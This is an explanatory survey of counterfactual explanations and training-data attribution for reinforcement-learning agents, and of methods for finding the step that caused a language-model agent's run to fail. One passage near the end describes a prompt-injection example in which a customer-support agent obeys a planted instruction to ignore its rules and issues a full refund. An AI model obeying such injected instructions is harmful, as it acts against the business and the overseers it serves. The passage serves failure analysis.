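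Frost and colleagues call these starting points "counterfactual states". Olson and colleagues use the same term for game images that a generative network has edited until the agent would choose a different action. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) shows examples from their method beside its own. One Space Invaders agent had a flaw that kept it from seeing its laser cannon, and neither method moved the cannon, even when the edited image was supposed to produce the opposite action. Such images can help show which parts of its input an agent responds to, but they don't show how the recorded game would have ended.

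### Why a fresh rollout is not a counterfactual

The earlier gust example showed that the average return over many rollouts can differ from what would have happened in one particular run. The difference is much larger in the following variant. The robot has the key and can cross in two ways. If it walks down the middle, it usually earns 10, but in one run out of five a gust blows it off and it earns −10. If it holds the rail, it always earns 9. In the recorded run, it walked down the middle and fell.

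An investigator puts the robot back at the start of the bridge and simulates many crossings. Walking down the middle earns an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6 points and holding the rail earns 9, so holding the rail is better by 3 points on average. That difference is the right one to use when deciding how the robot should cross next time. In the recorded run, however, there was a gust and the robot lost 10 points. Holding the rail would have earned it 9, which is 19 points better.

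The 19 comes from the same three steps as before, which researchers call abduction, action and prediction. A robot in the middle falls only in a gust, and this one fell, so the probability of a gust in this run is 1, not 0.2. If we then replace "walk down the middle" with "hold the rail" and keep the gust, the return is 9.

A fresh rollout leaves out the first step and draws a new gust each time. If the investigator compared the recorded −10 with new rollouts of the same action, she would find a 16-point improvement even though she had changed nothing. Replays of a language-model agent carry the same risk.

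In the four runs out of five without a gust, the rail would have lowered the robot's score by 1 point. The average difference over all runs is 0.2 × 19 + 0.8 × (−1) = 3, which matches the result from the rollouts. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) proves that, in general, the expected difference between two policies equals the average of the counterfactual differences over individual runs. Counterfactuals can therefore identify the runs in which another policy would have made the most difference.

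A large counterfactual difference doesn't prove that the agent chose badly. If holding the rail earned 5 instead of 9, walking down the middle would be the better choice on average (6 against 5), even though the robot that fell would have done 15 points better with the rail.

### The same data, two different answers

The rail in this example always gives the same result, so knowing about the gust is enough. The problem becomes harder if the alternative also involves chance. Suppose a robot that holds the rail falls in one run out of ten, for −10, and earns 9 otherwise. There are at least two possible reasons for the falls:

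| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Why robots fall while holding the rail | The stronger half of the gusts blow them off | They walk faster in calm air and trip in one calm run out of eight |
| Probability of falling in the middle | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability of falling at the rail | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1 |
| Expected return with the rail in the recorded run | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−10) = −0.5 | 9 |

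The two models give identical probabilities for every action, so the investigator could not tell them apart with any number of rollouts. Yet in the recorded run, holding the rail would have added 9.5 points under model A and 19 under model B. Recording the wind speed would help, because she could then see whether robots at the rail fall in gusts or in calm air. Even with only the outcomes, she can conclude that holding the rail would have helped, because every model that matches the probabilities puts the gain in this run between 9.5 and 19 points.

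Replaying a simulator with the same random numbers but a different action isn't always enough to determine what would have happened otherwise. Oberst and Sontag show why with an example that has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with the recorded action | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability with the alternative action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

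A program might simulate the environment by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, then going through the outcomes in order, adding up their probabilities until the total exceeds the number. If the recorded outcome was 2, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. With the alternative action, the same number gives outcome 3. If the programmer had listed outcome 4 before outcome 3, the same number would give outcome 4. Both versions simulate the environment correctly, so the answer depends on an arbitrary detail of the code.

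### The Gumbel-max model

In this example, outcome 3 seems the wrong answer. The alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before, so it is strange that it should turn a 2 into a 3. Oberst and Sontag exclude such results with a condition called *counterfactual stability*. If outcome i occurred, the alternative action can change it to outcome j only if

p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i

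where p is a probability with the recorded action and p′ is the probability with the alternative. In other words, the alternative must favour j more than it favours i. Here the ratio is 1 for outcome 2 and 2.5 for outcome 4, but only 0.83 for outcome 3. The result can therefore stay at 2 or change to 4.

The Gumbel-max model is a structural causal model that satisfies this condition. It gives every possible outcome a score, and the outcome with the highest score occurs:

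score of j = log p_j + g_j, where g_j = −log(−log u_j)

Each u_j is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The g_j follow a Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each outcome wins with its own probability. To answer a counterfactual question, a program draws many sets of these numbers and keeps only the sets in which the recorded outcome wins. It then replaces p with p′, leaves the g_j unchanged, and finds which outcome wins. In the example, the outcome remains 2 in about 77% of the kept sets and becomes 4 in the other 23%.

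For the rail, the Gumbel-max model gives the same answer as model A. When there are only two outcomes and the rail makes falling less likely, stability means the rail never causes a fall the robot would otherwise have avoided. This assumption is reasonable for most rails but false in model B, where robots trip in calm air. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data can't test such assumptions, because the Gumbel-max model makes the same predictions as any other model with the same probabilities.

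The researchers used their method to look for faults in a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A simulator produced 1,000 patient records under a good policy. They then hid each patient's glucose level and diabetes status, built a model from the remaining data, and trained a new policy on that model. The new policy appeared better than the original by two standard estimates, but it was worse in the full simulator. The counterfactual estimate was similarly optimistic, as expected, because the average of the counterfactuals has to match the model's ordinary predictions, and the model was wrong.

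The individual counterfactuals were more useful because, although false, they showed a doctor which records to read. In 10% of the records, the patient had died but, according to the model, would probably have been discharged under the new policy. In one of these, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted discharge because it had no glucose data, and in most records patients went home when treatment stopped and their other three vital signs were normal. A doctor with access to the full chart could spot this mistake.

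### Searching for a few better actions

An investigator may not have a particular alternative in mind. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, search for the best result that a recorded run could have had if at most k actions had been different. They first use the Gumbel-max model to calculate how likely each next state would have been at each step, given what happened in the record. Then they work backwards from the end of the run. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward from state s with r steps and c changes left. It is the larger of two values:

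- Keep the recorded action: its reward + the expected value of h(s′, r − 1, c)
- Change the action: the highest value, over the other actions, of the reward + the expected value of h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

Here s′ is the next state. The program stores and reuses each value of h, a technique called dynamic programming, so it doesn't have to try every combination of changes. For the robot's original run (skip, left, straight, with a return of 4), the best single change is to take the key. For the robot that fell in the gust, the best single change is to hold the rail.

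The search uses hindsight, so it can be a poor guide to what the agent should have done. If a robot holds the always-safe rail on a calm day and earns 9, the search will find that walking down the middle would have earned 10, although that is the worse choice on average. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that a sequence of actions can be suboptimal in retrospect even if it came from an optimal policy.

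They applied the method to records of 73 people who had received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was the severity of the patient's symptoms on a five-level scale, and the action was one of 11 session themes. With up to three changes to the themes, the estimated improvement was modest for most patients and exceeded 3% for only a fifth of them. For one patient it was 9.5%. The changes suggested for this patient clustered at three points, the first when the symptoms had begun to get worse again. The changes mainly replaced work on negative thoughts with behavioural activation, which encourages patients to take up activities again. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial considered this sensible.

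Her opinion is encouraging, but it concerns one patient, and the researchers did not test whether the explanations helped therapists. They estimated the effect of each theme from what happened to these patients. A therapist knows much more about a patient than a five-level score records, so hidden common causes may have distorted the estimates.

The best changes also depend on what would have happened by chance after the first change, so a single record can have several explanations. With up to four changes allowed, the therapy patients had fewer than ten explanations each on average. In simulated tasks with a lot of randomness, the number of explanations grew quickly as more changes were allowed, and Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend allowing only a few there. According to Saulières, a 2023 follow-up by Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez also uses dynamic programming, while a method by Gajcin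 and Dusparic uses an evolutionary algorithm to search.

### Dividing an effect between agents and environment

This search keeps every action it doesn't change as recorded, while COViz and the other simulation methods let the policy respond to the new situation. The clumsy robot always goes straight without the key but only half the time with it, so the two approaches give opposite answers about whether taking the key would have helped. Suppose it skipped the key, crossed the original calm bridge and earned 4. If it had taken the key and then repeated its recorded actions, it would have earned 10, a gain of 6. If the policy had instead chosen its actions after it took the key, it would have earned 0 on average, a loss of 4.

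*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides such an effect into a part that works through later actions and a part that works through the state of the environment. If the robot skips the key but walks as it would have walked with it, it goes straight half the time for 4 points and steps off half the time for −10, an average of −3. The change in walking lowers its score from 4 to −3, so the first part is −7. If the robot also has the key, its average rises from −3 to 0, because the key adds 6 points in the half of cases in which the robot stays on the bridge. The second part is therefore +3, and the total effect is −7 + 3 = −4.

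Adding the −7 to the gain of 6 from repeating the recorded actions gives −1, but this would be a mistake because the gain of 6 assumes that the robot always crosses safely. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that their two parts always add up to the total effect.

In the main example, an AI system recommends a treatment for a simulated sepsis patient in each round, and a clinician can override it. In one failed case, treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and chosen a different treatment. About 54% of the override's effect came from changes in the patient's condition, and the other 46% from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards.

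Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the second share between the two agents with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It adds the agents' responses one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each response changes the result. The AI received more of this share than the clinician did. They suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI's responses should receive only 73.5% of the blame for the original decision.

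The Shapley value ensures that the agents' shares add up to their joint effect. In tests with 8,728 alternative actions, the agents' separate effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95%. An agent can be involved and still receive a share of zero. In a delivery task, a language model gave instructions to two agents. When the researchers forced one of them to pick up a different object, the language model responded by changing the destination. It still received no share of the effect, because it could influence the environment only through the other agents' actions.

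All these percentages depend on an untestable assumption about the noise, much like the one behind the Gumbel-max model. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice and suggest calculating ranges instead, like the 9.5 to 19 points for the rail. The shares might then not add up exactly.

### Models that learn to edit a recording

The Gumbel-max model requires a list of possible next states with their probabilities, which isn't practical for video. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train neural networks to make counterfactual predictions directly. An ordinary world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A *counterfactual world model* also receives a recorded transition and predicts what a different action would have led to under the same chance events. Kim and colleagues compare the first to generating an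 image and the second to editing one.

Such models can be trained in two ways. If a simulator can repeat the same chance events with different actions, the network can learn from pairs of outcomes. If only ordinary recordings are available, the first step is to train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a predicted image of the next moment. Running this model backwards on a recorded image gives the noise that would have produced it. Running it forwards from the same noise with a different action then predicts what would have happened after that action.

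The second approach was tested on Chrome Dino, a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. The obstacles appear at random, whatever the dinosaur does. When used to show what would have happened if the dinosaur had jumped instead of standing still, an ordinary world model often generated different obstacles, while the counterfactual model mostly kept the recorded ones. The counterfactual model's average error in the obstacle area was 2.34, compared with 9.57 for the ordinary model.

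Kim and colleagues built these models to train agents rather than to explain them. Comparing actions under the same chance events makes it easier to tell a good decision from good luck. Agents trained with the counterfactual model collided with 3.8% of obstacles on average, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with the ordinary model, whose results varied widely between training runs.

Different causal models can fit the same data, but this does not harm training. Kim and colleagues prove that their learning signal is correct on average when it uses the exact counterfactuals of any causal model that matches the environment's probabilities. The choice of model does matter when explaining a single run. In both model A and model B, a robot that holds the imperfect rail earns 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−10) = 7.1 on average, so training with either model would lead it to prefer the rail to the middle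 of the bridge. But for the robot that fell, the two models' estimates of what it would have earned by holding the rail differ by 9.5 points.

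## Tracing a decision to the training data behind it

A counterfactual for the recorded run can show that the robot would have earned 10 points by taking the key, but not why the robot learned to skip it. That depends on its training episodes, which aren't in the run's log. Data attribution looks for the episodes responsible by estimating how the trained model would differ if some of its training data had been removed or given less weight.

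Suppose the robot learned from 100 recorded episodes of earlier robots. Those robots all walked straight across the bridge, but the wind sometimes caught the key.

| What happened | Episodes | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped the key and left by the side exit | 60 | 4 |
| Took the key and reached the door | 20 | 10 |
| Took the key and fell in the wind | 20 | −10 |

Taking the key earned 0 on average, so the robot learned to skip it. Without the 20 falls, the average would have been 10, and the robot would have learned to take the key. The falls explain the decision, even though the robot never touched the key or fell in the run being explained. A method that ranks the moments of that run, such as EDGE, could at best have identified the choice beside the key.

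Data attribution also covers the training history that action influence models leave out. For example, we could remove every episode that reached the door and retrain the robot. It should then stop taking the key if the door was its reason for taking it, but it might continue if it picks up anything shiny.

### Retraining without one group of episodes

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, apply this idea to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from existing recordings. They look for the smallest set of training trajectories whose absence would change the agent's action in a given state. There are far too many possible sets to test, so they group the trajectories first. The method has five steps:

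1. **Encode.** A sequence model reads each trajectory and outputs a list of numbers for every state, action and reward. The average of these lists represents the trajectory.
2. **Cluster.** An algorithm called X-means groups similar trajectories and chooses the number of groups itself.
3. **Summarise the data.** The method adds up the trajectories' lists and rescales the result into positive numbers that sum to 1. It does this for the full data set and for each version with one cluster missing.
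4. **Retrain.** For each cluster, it trains a new policy on all the other data, with the same algorithm, settings and initial weights.
5. **Attribute.** In the state in question, it finds the retrained policies whose actions differ most from the original action. If several tie, it picks the one whose data summary is closest to the original. The cluster missing from that policy's training data is the explanation.

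Suppose the robot's clusters match the three rows of the table. Removing the successful crossings does not change its decision, but removing the falls makes it take the key. Removing the 60 episodes without the key probably has the same effect, because offline algorithms tend to avoid actions missing from their data. The last step would then select the falls if removing 20 episodes alters the data summary less than removing 60.

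The rule always selects a cluster, even if none of the retrained policies changes its action. In that case, all the clusters tie at a difference of zero, and the method picks the one with the closest data summary.

### What the experiments found

Deshmukh and colleagues tested the method on a grid world with goals and lava (60 trajectories), the Atari submarine game Seaquest (717), and HalfCheetah (1,000). They cut the longer trajectories into pieces of 25 or 30 steps. Many trajectory clusters had recognisable themes, such as falling into the lava, refilling the submarine's oxygen or taking long forward strides. In the grid world, the method attributed one rightward move to three trajectories, including some that stayed far from the cell where the agent made the move. Distant trajectories could plausibly influence the move because value estimates spread from state to state during training.

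They also ran a smaller test on the Atari game Breakout. The table compares the retrained policies with the original in each task.

| Task | Retrained policies | States where they chose a different action | Policies with a higher estimated return than the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 10 | 2–14% | 0 |
| Seaquest | 8 | 90–94% | 2 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | – (continuous actions) | 3 |
| Breakout | 11 | 67–76% | 2 |

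According to Deshmukh and colleagues, the original policy's estimated return matched or exceeded that of every retrained policy in the three main tasks, because the retrained policies lacked important behaviours. But in 5 of 28 cases, their results show a higher estimate for the retrained policy. In Seaquest, the two clusters whose removal raised the estimate received 57% of all attributions.

Ten people who knew the grid world chose the trajectory they thought best explained an action, and their choice matched the method's 70% of the time. In a second task, they selected every trajectory they considered relevant. Nine of the ten selected one of the two attributed trajectories, but they selected the other no more often than a random one. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify the real influences about 30% of the time. That conclusion assumes the method's answers are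 correct, which the study needed to test.

Two teams later tried to reproduce the work, although the original code was available only for the grid world. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, found at least partial support for the claims that training on fewer trajectories lowers the estimated return, that trajectories in a cluster share a pattern, and that distant trajectories can influence a decision. They could not confirm that people correctly identify the attributed trajectories, and they found that the clusters changed between runs.

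Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) were more positive in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, where they considered the method effective. But participants in their larger human study found the explanations harder to interpret in more complex environments.

### Did the missing data change the decision?

Training involves chance, so a retrained policy may act differently even if the removed episodes were irrelevant. Suppose that 80% of training runs on the full data produce a robot that skips the key, and 20% produce one that takes it. If an investigator removes eight irrelevant clusters, one at a time, and retrains after each removal, the chance that at least one retrained robot takes the key is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. She would then blame a cluster that had nothing to do with the decision.

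Starting from the same initial weights doesn't solve this problem, because removing any data changes the sequence of updates. A proper control would involve retraining several times on the full data with different random seeds, and several times with randomly chosen sets of the same size removed, but Deshmukh and colleagues report neither.

In the Atari experiments, the retrained policies disagreed with the original policy almost as often as a random policy would. A random policy would disagree in about 94% of states in Seaquest, which has 18 actions, and 75% in Breakout, which has four. Some of the disagreements may be harmless, since many moves are interchangeable when no enemy is near. But if removing any cluster changes nearly every action, a changed action is very weak evidence that a particular cluster mattered.

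As one check on reliability, Deshmukh and colleagues trained a second Seaquest agent on the same data with a different algorithm and obtained similar attributions. But for both agents, the two clusters whose removal changed the data summary least received most of the attributions (57% and 56%). The summary doesn't depend on the training algorithm, so it alone could have produced much of the similarity. The disagreement rates for the two algorithms are also identical to four decimal places in all eight rows, which is almost impossible for separately trained policies and is probably a copying error.

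Near-duplicate episodes cause a different problem, because together they can determine a decision that removing any one of them wouldn't change. If we remove one of the robot's 20 falls, the average return for taking the key rises from 0 to only 0.26, and the robot still skips it. We would have to remove 12 falls to bring the average above 4 and change the decision.

Clustering is meant to solve this, but it works only if the encoder groups the right episodes together. Suppose the encoder separates episodes by side of the corridor, splitting the falls into two clusters of ten. Removing either cluster raises the average to 3.33, which is still below 4, so the decision doesn't change. It changes only when the cluster of 60 episodes without the key is removed. The explanation would then be that the robot skips the key because earlier robots skipped it, and the owner would never learn about the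 wind.

Clusters of long trajectories can also mix several behaviours. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides trajectories into behavioural segments and attributes actions to those segments. The explanations are more specific, but they still depend on how the method draws the segment boundaries.

### The cost of retraining

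The Seaquest analysis required nine trained policies, the original and one for each of the eight clusters. An investigator can reuse them to explain any number of decisions. Training all nine with five random seeds would take 45 runs, and testing every pair of clusters would add 28 more per seed. Removing the 717 original trajectories one at a time would take 717 runs per seed. For a large modern agent, even one extra training run may be too expensive.

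Some methods avoid retraining the agent. *Which Experiences Are Influential for Your Agent?* (2023) and its successor, *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (2024), use turn-over dropout for agents that learn repeatedly from a store of past experiences. This technique switches off a different part of the network for each experience during training. That part never learns directly from the experience, so running it alone approximates an agent trained without that experience.

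For some simpler models, researchers can calculate the effect of removing a record exactly. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, do this for estimates of how well a medical treatment policy would work, based on records of patients whose doctors made their own decisions. Their main method estimates the value of a treatment by averaging over similar recorded cases. The influence of a transition (one recorded step) is

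|estimate without the transition − estimate with it| ÷ |estimate with it|

A formula gives the exact change, including its effects on the values of earlier states, without refitting the model.

They applied this to blood pressure treatment in intensive care, using 6,863 transitions from 346 patient records to evaluate a policy. Six transitions each changed the estimate by more than 5%, and an intensive-care doctor examined them. In one, which had an influence of 29%, a patient's blood pressure appeared to plunge, but nobody treated it. The patient was alert and otherwise stable, so the doctor concluded that the reading was either an error or a brief, unimportant dip. In another, an incorrect time stamp made treatment seem to come too late. After the researchers corrected these records, the two transitions were no longer influential.

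This is a much more convincing use of attribution than the Seaquest results, because it needs no random retraining and the doctor could check the flagged records against the rest of the chart. But it explains an estimate of a policy's value, not why an agent chose an action. The flagged records also depend on the estimation method. In a cancer simulator, three other estimators each gave a different list of the most influential trajectories.

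Near-duplicates are a problem here too, because a transition's influence falls as the number of similar transitions grows, as Gottesman and colleagues show. Measuring influence is useful for finding isolated errors, but a clock that stamped every treatment an hour late could go unnoticed because no single record would have much influence.

### Agents that collect their own data

All these calculations keep the rest of the data fixed. An agent that learns online collects its own data as it trains, so removing an early episode would also have changed the later ones.

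Suppose a robot takes the key in its first run, steps off the bridge, and then skips the key in its next 99 runs. If we deleted the first run and trained a new robot on the other 99, it would probably also skip the key, because those runs contain no information about what the key is worth. The fall would then seem to have had no influence. If we instead deleted the first run and let the robot collect new runs, it might try the key again, reach the door, and learn to take the key every time.

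Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, calls the first approach replay and the second intervention. He proves that the two can give answers with opposite signs, even in a game with two slot machines and two rounds. An observation that looks harmful when the later data are fixed may have led the learner to collect better data. In general, replay can't settle the question even if the investigator knows its result for every possible set of later data, because those results don't show which data a changed learner would have collected.

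However, Rege shows that the gap becomes very small when the learning rate is low and the policy keeps trying every action. Logged data can also be enough if the learner affects its later data only through its actions. An investigator who knows the update rule and the action probabilities can then give more weight to the runs that the changed learner would have been more likely to produce, provided the logs include runs with the relevant actions.

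Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by looking at only one round of training at a time. Proximal policy optimisation alternates between collecting a batch of data and updating the policy on it, so within a round the data are fixed. For each record, they calculate

score = (gradient of the target) · (gradient of the record's training objective)

The target can be the log probability of a particular action or a proxy for the expected return. A positive score means learning from the record raises the target.

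In a simulated driving task, researchers traced how an agent learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had seemed to help or another action had not, whatever the traffic. Later, the most influential records came mainly from similar situations, with a car close ahead. Near the end, most influence scores were close to zero and dominated by noise. An investigator who examined only the last round could miss the records that had led the agent to slow down.

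The most harmful records tended to have wrong advantage estimates, so training rewarded bad actions or discouraged good ones. With harmful records filtered out, agents needed 20% to 67% fewer training rounds to match ordinary training. Hu and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation, so a high score doesn't mean the agent would have acted differently without the record.

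Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extend the analysis across rounds. They define influence as the change in the final policy if one record had been left out of one update and the agent had then continued training and collecting new data. Instead of retraining, they estimate how the resulting small change in the network's parameters would grow or shrink:

change after an update = A × change before it + B × change at the start of the round

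A describes how the update carries the earlier change forward, and B describes the effect of collecting different data. In a spacecraft-landing task, some records that looked harmful at first proved beneficial over several rounds.

They compared the estimates with the results of retraining over two rounds, including newly collected data. The table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects of removing sets of records, where 1 is a perfect match.

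| Method | Ant (a four-legged robot) | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF without the effect of new data | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Full RL-IF | 0.192 | 0.218 |

New data made almost no difference here, but a changed policy has little time in two rounds to alter the data it collects. Liu and colleagues note that the effect could be larger in other settings.

Correlations of about 0.2 are low, but they are better than chance and enough to improve training. Filtering with the simpler version of RL-IF reduced the number of simulated runs needed to match ordinary training by 42.8% on average. Filtering removes many records at once, so it can help even if it misjudges a lot of them. But an explanation of one decision relies on the few top-ranked records, and at this level of accuracy they could easily be the wrong ones.

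## Finding the step that decided a language-model agent's run

Investigators usually have a transcript of the agent's reasoning, messages and tool calls, but few can retrain a large language model to find out which data influenced a decision. When a run has failed, they want to know which step caused the failure.

The methods for games and robots don't transfer directly. A language-model agent's state is all the text the model receives before its next step. This text grows with every step, so the agent never returns to an earlier state, and counting visits to each state is useless. A run can last for hundreds of steps. The model also samples its output at random, so a second attempt from the same text may end differently. The agent's written reasons for its actions may not be what caused them.

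In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call issued the refund, but the agent had already decided on it in the previous step.

### Judging a transcript by reading it

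The easiest method is to have another language model read the transcript and name the step. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published a benchmark for this, Who and When, in 2025. It contains failed runs by teams of language-model agents, 126 from teams that an algorithm assembled and 58 from teams that people designed. Each run is labelled with the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step that introduced the error behind the failure.

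*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best early method found the decisive step in only 14.2% of runs. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent scores, comparing several methods without giving them the correct answer to the agents' task. The table shows how often each method named the right step.

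| Method | Model | Algorithm-assembled teams | Human-designed teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole transcript at once | GPT-4o | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Read one step at a time | GPT-4o | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| Repeatedly choose the half with the error | GPT-4o | 22.2% | 4.6% |
| ErrorProbe | GPT-4o | 38.6% | 21.8% |
| ErrorProbe | Qwen3.5-9B | 39.7% | 21.8% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |

*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) describes ErrorProbe as a method that works backwards from a visible symptom and runs tools to check the suspected steps, instead of relying on reading alone. GPT-4o is an old model and Qwen3.5-9B is a small one, so the table doesn't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

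Reading through a run fails partly because the consequences of an error are often easier to notice than the error itself. In one of the benchmark's runs, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page. The agent spent the following steps trying to recover, and each failed attempt looks worse than the click. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination.

The labels are also uncertain. Annotators need expertise in the task, and they may reasonably disagree about which step was decisive. Because the labels record people's judgement about the cause, matching them is weaker evidence that a method has found the decisive step than seeing the run succeed after that step is changed.

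### Learning from replays and from unlabelled failures

Replay can produce labels without annotators. AgenTracer, a 2025 method, replaces an action in a failed run with a correct one, replays the run, and trains a scoring model on the results, according to Shah. In the refund example, though, correcting either the decision or the tool call prevents the refund, so the labeller needs a rule for choosing which step to label, such as the earliest one that works. If the rest of the run is random, a replay may also succeed for reasons unrelated to the replacement.

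StepFinder, another method in Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' comparison, is trained on runs that were deliberately corrupted, so the location of the error is known. But artificial errors may not resemble real ones. With Qwen3.5-9B, StepFinder found the decisive step in 15.9% of the runs by algorithm-assembled teams and 13.3% of the other runs.

SOAP, which Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues developed, learns from runs that are known to have failed, with no labels for individual steps. A language model reads each step in context, and the average of its internal activations gives a list of numbers for that step. SOAP stacks the lists from all the reference runs and uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which they lie. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so these directions mainly describe ordinary behaviour. The strongest ones may reflect only writing style or format,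 and the weakest may be noise, so SOAP selects a band of directions and calculates

S = 1 / (average squared projection onto the band + a small constant)

A step that fits the ordinary pattern poorly has a small projection and therefore a high score.

To deal with downstream contamination, SOAP then passes some of each later step's score back to earlier steps. It weights the later scores by how much attention the language model pays from each later step to the earlier one:

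final score = S + γ × weighted average of the later steps' scores

Here γ is a constant between 0 and 1, not a discount factor. Suppose a step with a wrong tool argument scores 2, and the next and final step, which contains the error message, scores 3. With γ = 0.5, the first step's score rises to 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, while the final step's score stays at 3 because nothing follows it. SOAP now picks the step with the wrong tool argument instead of the one with the error message.

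But the weights may affect the scores less than they seem to. The second-to-last step has only one later step, so its weighted average is that step's score, however little attention connects the two. In this example, the tool argument would get the same 3.5 even if the last step barely depended on it.

SOAP also uses some labels, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues set aside 20% of the labelled runs to choose γ, the band and the model layers. They tested on half of the runs, including only 29 from the human-designed teams, so SOAP's 34.5% is about ten correct answers, compared with just over six for ErrorProbe. On one of the three other sets of runs they tested, ErrorProbe with GPT-4o did better than SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B (28.3% against 23.2%).

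### Replacing a step until the run succeeds

CausalFlow, developed by Bonagiri and colleagues, tests each step of a failed run except the last by changing it. A language model receives the step, what came before it, and feedback about the failure, then proposes K small corrections. The method substitutes each correction in turn and recomputes the rest of the run. A step receives a causal responsibility score of 1 if any of the K corrections leads to success, and 0 otherwise. If several succeed, CausalFlow keeps the one that changes the fewest words.

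The rule ignores luck, which can mislead here just as it can with retrained policies. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of succeeding whenever it redoes the rest of the run, and that an investigator rewords a harmless step five times. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

so the rule will blame the harmless step about two times out of three. Bonagiri and colleagues used K = 3, which lowers the figure to 49%. In a run with ten harmless steps, the rule would still flag about five of them.

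The remedy is again a control, here rerunning the original step equally often. Bonagiri and colleagues describe no comparison that includes such a control. They compare CausalFlow with Self-Refine and Self-Reflection, two methods that revise the agent's answer more broadly. They also report how often a flagged step has a correction that reverses the outcome, but having such a correction is nearly the definition of a flagged step.

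As a second check, CausalFlow has two language models criticise the proposed causes. It averages the responsibility score with the two critics' verdicts, each weighted by the critic's confidence, and keeps the step if the average is at least 0.5. A step with a responsibility score of 1 therefore passes if one critic agrees with a confidence of 0.5, even if the other disagrees. The critics also rely on reading, so they have the same difficulty as other models that read transcripts.

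In most of the repaired runs, only one or two steps received a score of 1, which is some evidence that luck was less common than in the example. The table shows the share of failed runs that CausalFlow repaired.

| Task | Failed runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 330 | 52.4% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 488 | 41.2% |
| Difficult web searches (SealQA Hard) | 146 | 21.9% |
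| Medical web searches (MedBrowseComp) | 335 | 44.5% |

The researchers tested the program repairs by running the corrected code. They tested the web-search repairs much less rigorously, using a language model to predict whether the edited run would have succeeded. A manual check of 30 repairs for each search task supported 90.9% of those predictions for SealQA Hard and 86.2% for MedBrowseComp.

The model that wrote the corrections had the right answer in its prompt, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, performance fell by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard and 6 on MedBrowseComp. If the first figure refers to the same repair rate as the table, that rate drops from 21.9% to about 1%. Many of those repairs may therefore show that a model given the answer can steer the agent to it, not that the original step caused the failure.

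The programming results are more convincing, because removing the answer slightly improved them. Even there, Self-Refine repaired 80.3% of its own failed attempts, although with larger edits. (The MBPP figures also contain an error somewhere, since the listed passes and failures add up to 1,011 for 947 tasks.)

Bonagiri and colleagues describe DoVer as a method for teams in which one agent coordinates the others. It divides the log wherever the coordinator makes a new plan, so each segment contains one plan and the attempt to carry it out. A language model reads the segments and suggests what might have gone wrong. DoVer then changes the suspected step and reruns the team from a saved checkpoint.

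DoVer tests a few hypotheses instead of every step, so there are fewer chances for a repair to succeed by luck, but it can't find a step that nobody suspected. A failed repair doesn't rule out the suspected step, because the replacement may have been poor or a later error may have ruined the run anyway. A successful repair supports the hypothesis only if it works more often than rerunning the same segment unchanged.

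### Resampling a step and comparing outcomes

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, accounts for chance by replaying a step many times. Each time, it keeps everything before the step as recorded, has the same model choose that step again, and lets the run continue. It then compares the share of bad outcomes with the outcome of the recorded run and calculates a confidence interval for the difference.

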